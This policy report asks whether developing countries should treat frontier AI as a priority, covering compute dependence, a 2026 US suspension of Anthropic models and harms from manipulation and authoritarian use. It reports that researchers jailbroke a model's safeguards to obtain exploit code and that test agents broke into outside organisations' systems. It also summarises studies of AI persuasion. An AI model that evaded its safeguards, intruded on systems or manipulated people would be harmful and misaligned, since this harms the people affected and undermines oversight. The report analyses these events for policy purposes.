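# Whether superintelligence and autonomous AI are policy questions for developing countries now

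## What the dispute is about

Governments of low- and middle-income countries get conflicting advice about advanced artificial intelligence. Some researchers and officials tell them that AI at or above human ability will disrupt their economies and security no matter who builds it, and that they should help write the rules now. Others reply that these countries have more immediate problems, both with AI and in other areas, and that working on superintelligence takes time away from electricity, schools and an effective privacy law.

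A communications ministry with four people working on AI might be invited to international talks on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Preparing properly would occupy two of them for a month. In that same month, the team might also be needed for a data protection bill in committee, a technical review of the rural connectivity tender, and advice to the health service on a chatbot that a vendor is offering its clinics. Four people could not do all of this. Richer governments are short of such staff too. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first assessment from a forty-expert body that the General Assembly established in 2025, found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand the technology and adapt their rules to it.

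Whether the ministry should decline the talks depends, to begin with, on what the talks are about.

### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science of AI risk, uses a stricter threshold of all or almost all cognitive tasks and calls such a system hypothetical. Superintelligence, which has no entry in the report's glossary, is AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field.

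Writers on poorer countries often use a lower or less definite threshold. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) discuss systems that do economically valuable tasks at or above human level, which they expected within five to ten years. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) treat AGI as a gradual shift, with autonomous systems taking over a substantial share of scientific discovery, economic coordination and administration. When a minister hears that "AGI is coming", the term could mean any of these. A gradual shift could be far along before anyone agrees that a machine has matched people at everything.

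The term "autonomous systems" covers both AI agents and autonomous weapons. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and networks, with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, taking actions on the web and passing tasks to other agents as examples of what agents do. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Banks and tax offices might use agents, while autonomous weapons belong to armies and armed groups. A country at peace with a large outsourcing industry has more to fear from agents, but a country with an insurgency on its border may be more concerned about autonomous weapons.

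Loss of control is the least settled term in this dispute, and officials who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it has happened. It broadly means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a stricter definition, taken from the 2026 safety survey, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public sources, quotes a practitioner who finds the term "poorly defined to date", and notes that it could technically cover both a chatbot slipping past a guardrail and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown. In the loose sense, loss of control happens every day wherever people use chatbots, but in the strict sense it remains hypothetical. That is still true after 2026,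 when AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' computers, as OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that summer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a passive form of losing control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control gradually weakens. This does not require AI systems to resist people, and a government could move towards it through a series of procurement contracts.

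Compute means the chips, data centres and software needed to train and run AI models. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The difference between open and closed models matters in practice to a government with little compute, because a company can withdraw a closed model that it hosts but cannot recall an open-weight model it has released. The United Nations panel counts this as an advantage for sovereignty, but lists as drawbacks that users can remove the safeguards and that the developer cannot see misuse or step in.

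People who doubt that poor countries should focus on AGI mostly want more applied AI, meaning existing and often small systems for specific uses. For example, the panel reports that AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. This worked because a care network already existed to treat the people the screening identified.

### Who builds frontier AI, and what it can do

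Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. According to the United Nations panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", so these counts, if anything, understate the concentration. The United States also has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries have 10%. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, so many of the decisions about safeguards, access and release belong to companies, and a government that wants to affect those decisions needs a way to influence the companies.

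AI models have improved quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. These figures go up to spring 2026, and newer models have done better since. The length of software task that a leading system can finish on its own may matter more for policy. One study found that this length was doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, agents will soon complete work that takes a human programmer days or weeks.

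The systems are still not dependable enough for a district office. The panel finds them weak on factual accuracy, complex projects with many steps, and performance across languages and cultures. The last weakness most affects countries whose languages have little digital text. Over a billion people nonetheless use conversational AI every week, though adoption is much lower in poorer countries.

### Which countries

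"Developing countries" here means low- and middle-income countries in the World Bank's classification, which sorts economies by national income per person. This report treats China separately, whatever its income, because it builds frontier AI. Much of the literature instead uses "Global South", a political term for roughly the same places, which authors define differently. Abungu and colleagues include more than 130 countries but exclude China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore. Lechuga López and Lara use the term for regions in a structurally weak position, with large populations, low output per person, much informal work and little control over strategic technology.

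These choices change what an author can truthfully claim. In 2024 *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, said that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country. That is presumably true only if China doesn't count as a developing country.

Even with China set aside, developing countries vary too much for one answer to suit them all. India trains its own language models, has a very large software workforce and sits in the G20. It has bargaining power and enough officials to send a delegation to safety talks without leaving another office short-staffed. Kenya builds no frontier models, but it has a lively technology sector, a mobile-money system that most adults use, and online workers whose jobs AI could take. It might reasonably send one person and choose which subjects to follow.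 In Chad, most people have no electricity, so the case for sending anyone to discuss superintelligence has to be far stronger, unless someone else pays for the travel and preparation.

### The 118 countries

Both sides cite a count from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the United Nations advisory body. It covers states' participation in seven prominent international AI governance efforts outside the United Nations. Seven countries were party to all seven, another 68 had joined at least one, and 118 had joined none. Of those 118, 48 are in the African group (out of 54 states), 44 in the Asia-Pacific group (out of 54), 25 in the Latin American and Caribbean group (out of 33), one in the Eastern European group, and none in the Western group.

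The sample consisted of the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement of 2023, and the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. A country counted as a party only if it had endorsed the text, so membership of the European Union or the African Union alone was not enough. India and Kenya both signed at Bletchley, while Chad is among the 118.

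The count is sound, but people have since used it to support claims that a count cannot establish. Writing as the advisory body's co-chairs, Artigas and Manyika said in *Unlocking AI's potential for all* that the 118 countries "have not been included". The 2026 panel, citing the UN's trade and development body, described them as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". A missing signature doesn't show whether a country was left out or chose to stay away. Membership rules did exclude countries from some of the texts. One of the seven is a G7 statement, so only G7 members could have joined them all, and the seven countries that did are exactly the G7. The sample also omits UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, which were open to states outside such groups. It ends in 2024, before the UN debates of 2026.

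Some of the 118 countries do have a stake in the technology. According to draft United Nations slides on the advisory body's work, nine of them are among the top 60 AI nations. But the 2026 panel reports that less than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, so many of the absent governments had not decided what they wanted at home, let alone what to ask for in Seoul.

The absence of 118 countries from these talks gives rise to the dispute but cannot settle it, because people disagree about what the talks achieve. Those who think the talks are writing the rules for a world-changing technology see the absence as a scandal, while those who think the talks only produce communiqués may see it as a sensible way to save resources.

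### Three claims inside "it matters"

Someone who tells a finance minister in a poor country that superintelligence matters may be making three separate claims. The first is that developments in advanced AI will change life in the country. The second is that the country can influence how the technology develops or the terms on which it arrives. The third is that the subject deserves some of the government's scarce attention now, ahead of whatever would otherwise receive it.

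People often conclude that advanced AI should be a policy priority for developing countries because it will affect them, but that conclusion does not follow. A labour official in a country that earns much of its foreign exchange from call centres may fully accept Abungu and colleagues' argument that firms in rich countries may bring such work home and automate it, and still keep her staff out of the frontier AI talks. She may doubt that attending would change what the companies build. The measures that would reduce the harm are retraining, a wider range of exports and a tax system that relies less on payrolls, and she is already working on these under other names. She can consistently accept the claim about effects, doubt the one about influence and reject the one about priority.

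A country can have good reason to prepare for AI developments it cannot influence, though sceptics sometimes write as if lack of influence settled the question of priority. Island states, for example, pay forecasters even though they cannot steer cyclones. If the official could learn two years early that automated call handling was about to become cheap and reliable, that would justify a few weeks of someone's time, even with no hope of slowing it down. The advisory body made a modest version of this point when it argued that every society needs some baseline capacity to judge what AI can and cannot do, whether it buys, borrows or builds the technology. Someone able to judge a vendor's chatbot can probably also read a safety evaluation.

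Abungu and colleagues make the argument that most clearly depends on all three claims. Most of their paper is about effects. They argue that highly capable AI would worsen each of these countries' existing weaknesses, such as fragile institutions, reliance on cheap labour and recurring armed conflict, and at the extreme could cause human extinction. They conclude that everyone who cares about these countries must use the means available to influence how the technology develops. That conclusion holds only if those means work and using them is worth the attention and resources required. They acknowledge that existing problems already take up much of both.

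Lechuga López and Lara make the claim about effects without taking a position on when AGI will arrive. They worry that as AI systems come to allocate credit, insurance and contracts, these systems will favour people with stable identities and traceable transactions, and will overlook a market trader without records long before any machine could do her job. If they are right, some of the routine work that the sceptics want, such as building civil registries and basic public services, might also help countries prepare for advanced AI.

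### Where the two sides part

Once the terms are made precise, four disagreements remain. One is whether work on advanced AI takes time away from present needs, as the case against engaging assumes. It plainly does in a ministry with four people, but it may not in Delhi. Where foreign donors or universities pay for the work, the money might never have gone to connectivity anyway. This is an empirical question, but both sides tend to assert an answer without giving evidence.

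They also disagree about timing. Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, and a government that expects it in the 2050s can leave the matter to its successors. The United Nations panel calls the difficulty with waiting an evidence dilemma, because policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to decide. That problem is real, but it does not give a poor country a reason to put AI ahead of other slow emergencies, several of which are supported by better evidence.

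The dispute is also about how far autonomous systems already reach. If agents and autonomous weapons already operate inside developing countries, or attack their networks from outside, the forecasts matter much less and the subject becomes ordinary security policy. If these systems are still mostly confined to laboratories and wars elsewhere, the sceptics have the stronger case for now.

The most important disagreement may be about influence. Few people on either side doubt that the actions of a handful of American and Chinese companies will affect countries such as Kenya and Chad. They disagree about whether those countries can change any of what the companies do, alone or in a bloc, by signing declarations, bargaining over access to markets and minerals, or voting at the United Nations. A government that knew the answer would know how to respond to an invitation to international talks on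 AI.

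## The case from dependence on foreign infrastructure and models

Most developing countries buy advanced AI from abroad. A government that will never train a frontier model may still run its tax helpline on one. People in another country then decide what the helpline costs, whether it keeps running and which questions it refuses to answer. Those who argue from dependence say this is enough to make frontier AI a policy question now. Their argument rests on the growing number of services that stop when someone abroad changes a rule, so it does not depend on when AGI arrives.

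The remedy they propose is usually called sovereign AI. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines this as the ability to govern strategically important AI systems under national law while keeping enough control over data, compute, safety and model adaptation. Few people use the term to mean self-sufficiency. The paper describes a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence with foreign providers", and the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments on technology, holds that no country can claim to be self-sufficient in AI. Since every country depends on others, it helps to know how fast a decision made abroad takes effect at each layer of the technology, and what a country could use instead.

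### Layer by layer

Nvidia, an American company, has around 80% of the world market for AI processors by common estimates, and the United States government decides which countries may buy the best ones. Huawei leads the market in China but sells little elsewhere. Canada, South Korea and Britain have smaller makers, but building a national system on their products would be risky. A developing country therefore has few substitutes. However, chips that have already been delivered keep working after an export ban, so the harm builds over years as they age and competitors buy newer ones.

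Electricity is mostly a domestic matter, and many developing countries are short of it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that regions with weak grids, too little water or poor connections struggle to deploy AI systems, however good their software is. A data centre in such a region could fail even if no foreign government restricted anything. A ministry worried about dependence and one worried about rural electrification would want many of the same power stations. They might still disagree about where to build power lines, because a data centre needs a steady supply at one site, while villages need a network.

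*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) sorts countries into three groups by the AI chips that the largest cloud companies rent out there. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to running them, and "Compute Desert" countries host none. In the same Oxford group's 2025 census, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 33 countries had AI compute in a public cloud, which leaves around 160 in the Compute Desert. Of the 33, 24 had hardware for training and nine had hardware only for inference (running a finished model). South Africa was the only one of the 33 in Africa, and Brazil the only one in South America.

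The census found 132 hubs, with similar numbers in the United States (26), the European Union (27) and China (22). But the count does not reflect the size of each hub, so a country with one hub may have very little compute. The United Nations panel's figures for computing power show the United States far ahead, though they cover a different sample and cannot be combined with the census.

A developing country may not control the compute on its own territory. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu ask in *AI Compute Sovereignty* how much compute a country hosts, what nationality the data centres' owners are, and who supplies the accelerators, the specialised chips they use. A country can host a lot of compute and still depend on foreign owners and chip suppliers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* found that American companies operated 48% of a sample of 775 data centre projects outside the United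 States, weighted by investment value. This is a first estimate from public data, and it includes rich countries, so the share in developing countries could be higher or lower.

A cloud provider's ownership matters because a ministry that rents compute accepts the provider's terms, and the provider is subject to its home government's laws. Yasmine Abdillahi explains in the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* that American export control law generally follows the technology and the company, wherever the server is. If Kenya required hospital chatbots to run on machines in Nairobi, they might respond faster, but a US government order to an American operator could still affect those machines. The hospital could instead hire a Chinese operator, often for less money, or a local one, though the local operator would probably have bought its chips from Nvidia, an American company.

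With hosted models, a foreign decision, even one only about price, can take effect within hours. In July 2026 the American company Anthropic planned to remove Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful publicly available model, from ordinary subscriptions and charge for it by use, at $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $50 per million written. After customers complained online, the company postponed the change for a few days, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). At those rates, a clinic service with 100,000 conversations a day, each with 2,000 tokens read and 500 written, would pay $4,500 a day, or about $1.6 million a year. Most clinics would choose a cheaper model, but often one from another foreign company.

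Almost no country can build an equivalent model itself. Paras Chopra, founder of the Indian research lab Lossfunk, calls it "a compute and funding game" in Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*, and experts in the same article estimate that closing India's compute gap would cost tens of billions of dollars. Rules made abroad also affect developing countries. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, list "regulatory spillover" among the pressures on developing countries, which have to adapt their institutions to it.

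Developing countries have the most freedom with applications, because local firms write the software that farmers and nurses use and can switch models if they have planned for it. TechCentral's *The US just showed it can switch off our AI* describes Siglia, a South African start-up whose 275 software bots for corporate clients stopped when access to Fable 5 ended one Friday in June. The co-founder found out on Sunday morning. Anthropic's older models were still running that weekend, so switching to one automatically would presumably have kept many of the bots working. The article is an opinion piece based on one founder's account, and he had been using the model for only a few days. Firms with more to lose than Siglia could easily fail to set up a backup model too.

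### How dependence leads to frontier AI

Countries also depend on foreign aircraft parts and payment networks, but advanced AI raises a further concern because models are taking on more of the work of states and firms. Losing access to a model that only drafts letters is a nuisance. Once agents process customs declarations, repair a bank's software or staff a health line at night, decisions about the model also affect those services. Home governments have more reason to control more capable models, so the models most worth relying on are likely to be the ones they restrict.

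American policy has moved in that direction. Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?* describes a contest that is "moving up the stack". In June 2026, four years after restricting the chips that rivals needed to build advanced AI, the US government restricted who could use a finished model. Companies also limit use by releasing models to selected customers and adding safeguards that make a model refuse certain requests. All of these measures affected users abroad in 2026.

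### Who received the restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is strong at finding software flaws, through Project Glasswing. It did not release the model to the public because it lacked safeguards good enough to prevent misuse and knew of no other developer that had them. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the United States government, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join. By then the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws.

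Anthropic did not name the countries. Business Today (2026) repeated a Financial Times list of 14, on which India is the only developing country and the others are rich countries such as Switzerland, Japan and New Zealand. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries, and those missing could include another developing country. Financial Express reported that the Indian recipients included government agencies, but NDTV's *India joins select countries with access to Anthropics' Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not published their names. India is therefore the only developing country that public reports identify as having access in June 2026, and only selected organisations there had it.

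OpenAI similarly limited the release of its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, giving access to the European Commission and offering "trusted access" to verified defenders, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The paper also raises the concern that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide* (2026) cites the International Monetary Fund's finding that developing countries' cybersecurity frameworks for finance are often inadequate, and predicts that models like Mythos will put these countries further behind.

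A country outside the programme can still benefit from it. Many of the new partners maintain software used all over the world, and a bank in Dhaka gets the repaired version too if someone there installs it. The bank gets no help with software its own staff wrote. It also has little time to prepare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. Defenders who have to wait until then will get such a model at the same time as attackers.

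### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had heavy safeguards so that the public could use it. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to end access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. The order did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

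The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 had returned slightly earlier, but only for some American organisations, while Anthropic continued to negotiate access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

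The direct damage in developing countries was probably small. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and the Atlantic Council article concedes that few institutions had come to rely on either model. The article objects to the procedure, in which one government cut off access overnight, without warning or appeal, and African governments learned of it from the news. It adds that Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon, after refusing contract terms that would have allowed its models to be used in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The article does not establish that this dispute led to the directive, but foreign customers still depended on Anthropic's relations with the US government.

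India lost access to Fable 5 at the same moment as everyone else, even though it accounts for 5.8% of Claude.ai use, second only to the United States, according to Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative*. American customers lost access too, which makes it hard to present the order as an attack on poor countries. But an American firm could take its complaint to a senator, an option that a bank in Lagos did not have. The episode may not remain unusual. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

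### Models that refuse

Users with access to a model can still be blocked from using it for some tasks. Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparently dangerous cybersecurity tasks. It deliberately sets them to catch some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After the suspension, it added a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Those requests then go to an older model. A programmer in a Ghanaian tax office might notice only that the tool had become worse at fixing her code, and she would have had no say in how large the safety margin should be.

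Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, described a more serious case to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026. Hugging Face hosts AI models for others to download, and OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems that summer. According to the Indian Express, he told the Council that Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model to defend itself because the model faced fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. A strict filter can block defenders as well as attackers, because someone analysing an attack has to ask a model many of the same questions as someone planning one.

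Delangue's company, Hugging Face, distributes open models, so he has a stake in how this incident is interpreted, and one incident does not show how often filters obstruct defenders. But Hugging Face is well known and has good contacts in the American AI industry. If it found the American tools too restrictive in an emergency, a central bank in Lusaka should not count on better service.

### The Invisibility Hypothesis

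Dependence can also cause harm much more slowly than a shutdown would. Lechuga López and Lara argue that AI could push people such as the market trader without records out of economic life while every system kept running. They assume that AI systems will increasingly coordinate economic and political decisions, from loans to public programmes, and add that such systems work with what they can verify, standardise and audit. They call people who leave records of that kind "machine-legible". Many informal workers and small producers in poorer countries leave few such records and would become economically invisible.

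The exclusion would reinforce itself. If an automated lender turns down a trader, she has no loan to repay, so she builds no repayment record, and the next lender has even less information about her. A person's economic and political standing would then depend less on her skills or intelligence than on her access to infrastructure, whether institutions include her, and her country's place in the world.

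The paper contrasts this with colonial economies, which were brutal but needed people's labour. A highly automated economy might need only a region's land and minerals. The paper describes a good future in which expert advice is cheap everywhere and location stops mattering, and a bad one in which whole populations become irrelevant. It presents something in between as most plausible, a sharper version of present inequality in which exclusion grows gradually and comes to seem normal.

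This argument is conceptual. The paper's only data are world maps of income per person, political corruption and population, which give background but do not test the hypothesis. Researchers could test it by comparing how often lenders approved informal traders before and after automating their decisions. Approval rates could rise or fall, since mobile-money records may also make traders visible to lenders who would never have considered them before.

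The hypothesis also supports sovereign AI less than it first seems to. Lechuga López and Lara expect exclusion to fall on individuals and classes, while elites in poor countries stay connected. A national model in a national data centre could exclude the same trader. If they are right, how lenders and ministries use AI, and whether people can contest a refusal, matter at least as much as who owns the chips.

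### Open-weight models as a substitute

One objection to the dependence case is that a country can avoid much of the problem by downloading open-weight models. Once such a model is on a government's own machines, its maker cannot withdraw it, raise its price or tighten its filters. The events of 2026 partly support this objection. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the findings that got Fable 5 suspended, and Hugging Face could turn to a Chinese model. As the ban ended, Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reported that a Chinese model had matched a top American one on key cybersecurity benchmarks.

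US export controls on encryption are a precedent. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and its companies sold weakened products abroad. The Atlantic Council article attributes the end of the controls to open-source alternatives that made them hard to enforce, along with commercial demand and joint pressure from Europe. African countries benefited when the controls ended, but they had no say in the decision.

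Large AI models need much more powerful hardware than encryption software, which runs on almost any computer. A small model with 8 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. A model with a trillion parameters stored the same way takes up 500 gigabytes and needs a server with several expensive accelerators, steady power and staff who can keep it running. TechCentral, which wants South Africa to invest heavily in open models, admits that advanced chips are scarce because American labs are buying up the supply. A government can rent the hardware from a foreign cloud company, but then it again depends on a cloud contract. For now, local inference suits a translation tool or a farming helpline better than it suits agents that maintain a bank's software.

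Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, and their makers may stop publishing new versions. Many of the strongest come from China, so the Atlantic Council article describes a move to Chinese suppliers as a choice between two foreign dependencies, citing content controls that serve the Chinese state and past allegations of backdoors in infrastructure. These concerns are fair for a Chinese cloud service but apply less to a downloaded model, because the maker cannot shut it off, although anything the maker trained into it remains.

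Given these replies, open weights are useful mainly as insurance. If a ministry kept a tested open-weight model in reserve, a suspension like the one in June would degrade its service but not end it. This is probably the cheapest protection available to a country with few chips and few engineers.

### Whether superintelligence has anything to do with it

Neither the problems described so far nor their remedies depend on whether AI ever surpasses human intelligence. Governments already know how to deal with an unreliable foreign supplier. They write notice periods into contracts, keep a second supplier, store copies of their data at home and rehearse what to do in an outage. The Atlantic Council article proposes similar measures: local hosting, a wider choice of suppliers, shared African computing capacity and negotiation as a bloc.

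Talk of superintelligence could even lead governments to make worse purchases. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites material in which Nvidia and Microsoft promote "sovereign" AI and cloud products. A government that fears being left behind by a world-changing technology may be easily persuaded to buy these products, and could end up seeking independence by buying from the companies it wanted to depend on less.

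This objection mostly succeeds as an argument against putting superintelligence on a finance minister's agenda. Dependence is a reason to treat frontier models as a supply risk, which requires only modest assumptions about where AI is heading. Some assumptions are still necessary, because shared African capacity could take five to ten years to build, by the Atlantic Council article's estimate. That capacity would be very valuable if models were running customs and payments by then, but might be a poor use of money if they were still mostly drafting letters.

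Ordinary procurement also leaves a gap, because a notice period binds the supplier but not the supplier's government. In June, Anthropic itself got no notice. To judge how likely another suspension is, an official has to know which abilities worry the US government and which models are close to having them, and this requires following the safety debate about frontier AI at least in outline.

Companies and the United States government may also be setting the rules for the next suspension without these countries. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to score jailbreaks, the techniques that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic describes a draft with four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how little effort it requires and how easily others could find it. The company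 wants governments to have a clearer standard for when to act, and hopes the work can begin a template for international coordination. None of the criteria covers the harm to users of losing the model. That is reasonable in a measure of danger, but someone has to weigh that harm before switching a model off. A health ministry might want advance warning for hospitals, or a rule that disables only the risky function, and it would have to ask for these while the companies and the United States government are still working out the procedure.

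## The case from exposure to harms that begin elsewhere

A country that uses no foreign AI could still be harmed by what others do with it. Abungu and colleagues make the fullest case for this worry in their 2024 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The "highly capable AI" in their title would match or beat people at economically valuable work. It would also act as an agent with long-term goals, comparing several plans and changing course when circumstances changed. They base this forecast on scaling, because models have grown more capable as developers trained them with more data and computing power, and they expect this to continue. As an example of an early agent, they cite one that had ordered a pizza by phone.

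Each argument combines a predicted capability with a weakness that many poorer countries already have. The conclusion is that the capability would do more harm there than elsewhere. The six channels of harm are a harsher economy, deadlier armed conflict, entrenched authoritarian rule, manipulation, the subordination of local cultures, and mass death caused by misaligned systems, meaning systems whose goals depart from human values. The economic channel depends mainly on how soon firms automate the work they now send abroad, and the military one on weapons that are already spreading. The other four depend more on institutions, public attitudes and how AI models behave.

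Myanmar is the precedent for this argument. Less than 1% of its people were online in 2011, and roughly 44% were by 2020. They gained information and ways to earn money, but the new platforms also carried hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. The technology came from abroad, and the country had less than a decade to adapt to it. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that a poor country can go from almost no contact with a technology to serious harm from it within a few years.

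### Authoritarian rule

Repression needs a lot of staff. Someone has to read the messages, follow the dissidents and, in the worst case, fire on the crowd, and any of these people may refuse. Abungu and colleagues expect highly capable AI to make governments less dependent on them. A government could leave AI agents running indefinitely to watch its critics, block unwelcome posts and send opponents personalized threats. It could also discredit a rival with realistic fake videos. If the ruler could control them, AI-controlled weapons would be less likely than soldiers to disobey out of conscience or stage a coup. Abungu and colleagues expect repression to last longer as well as become harsher, because a ruler who needs fewer willing helpers is harder to remove.

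These countries have few institutions that could stop it. Many have no data protection law, or have one that nobody enforces. Courts are often corrupt or under political influence, and civil society groups lack money or have come under government influence. Authoritarian rule was also common in the past, with about 25 of 45 African countries going through one-party or military rule between 1960 and 1980, and only four Latin American countries free of dictatorship in 1977.

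Their evidence that governments already use AI for surveillance is fairly good. They cite reports of AI surveillance aimed at journalists, activists and politicians in Uganda and Zimbabwe, and similar reports from Latin America, Asia and the Middle East. These reports leave little doubt that governments want such tools and can get them, but they do not show that the tools keep governments in power longer, which is the central prediction.

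The historical evidence is weaker. The paper calls it "infinitely likely" that officials who follow long-serving repressive ones will feel emboldened to act the same way. But it also acknowledges the wave of democratisation that began in the 1970s, when many successors did the opposite. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay, all on the paper's list of 1960s dictatorships, now hold competitive elections.

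In this channel, only the tool comes from abroad; the country's own government does the harm. This is a problem for anyone urging governments to pay more attention to advanced AI, because in a repressive state the security service may be the first office to act on the advice. Abungu and colleagues also address researchers and civil society, who are probably a better audience for this part of the argument.

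### Manipulation

Abungu and colleagues describe manipulation as influence that exploits people's biases or misrepresents information, and so damages their ability to decide for themselves. They expect future systems to be better at it because they will have more information about each user and will converse so quickly and naturally that people will treat them as friends. They consider people easier to manipulate when they have high trust in technology and less schooling.

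*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) strongly supports the claim about capability. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI models shifted opinion by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In the fourth, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser.

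The AI won largely because it supplied more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants largely could not tell true claims from false ones.

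So Abungu and colleagues were right to expect AI to be highly persuasive, but they may have been wrong about why. Participants found the slowed-down AI more human, yet it persuaded them less. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), reports that research on tailoring messages to the individual is also divided, with one team finding a significant advantage and another only a small one. A false friendship with a chatbot might still matter over a year of daily use, which a 14-minute chat cannot test.

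The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This makes lasting indoctrination somewhat less worrying, but it does little to protect an election, because a campaign could hold its conversations in the final week. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes.

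None of this shows that people in poorer countries are easier to manipulate. Hackenburg and colleagues studied fluent English speakers who volunteered for online surveys. The AI's lead over humans was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), but well-educated people can also know little about a British policy.

Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or health supplements, while a control group read one-sided cards instead. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act, for example by agreeing to sign a petition or giving up part of a bonus, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. The country comparison combines people who talked to the AI with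 people who only read the cards, so Indian participants may have been readier to sign or give up money regardless of the AI. Testing whether AI manipulates Indians more easily would require comparing how much the AI added to the effect of the cards in each country.

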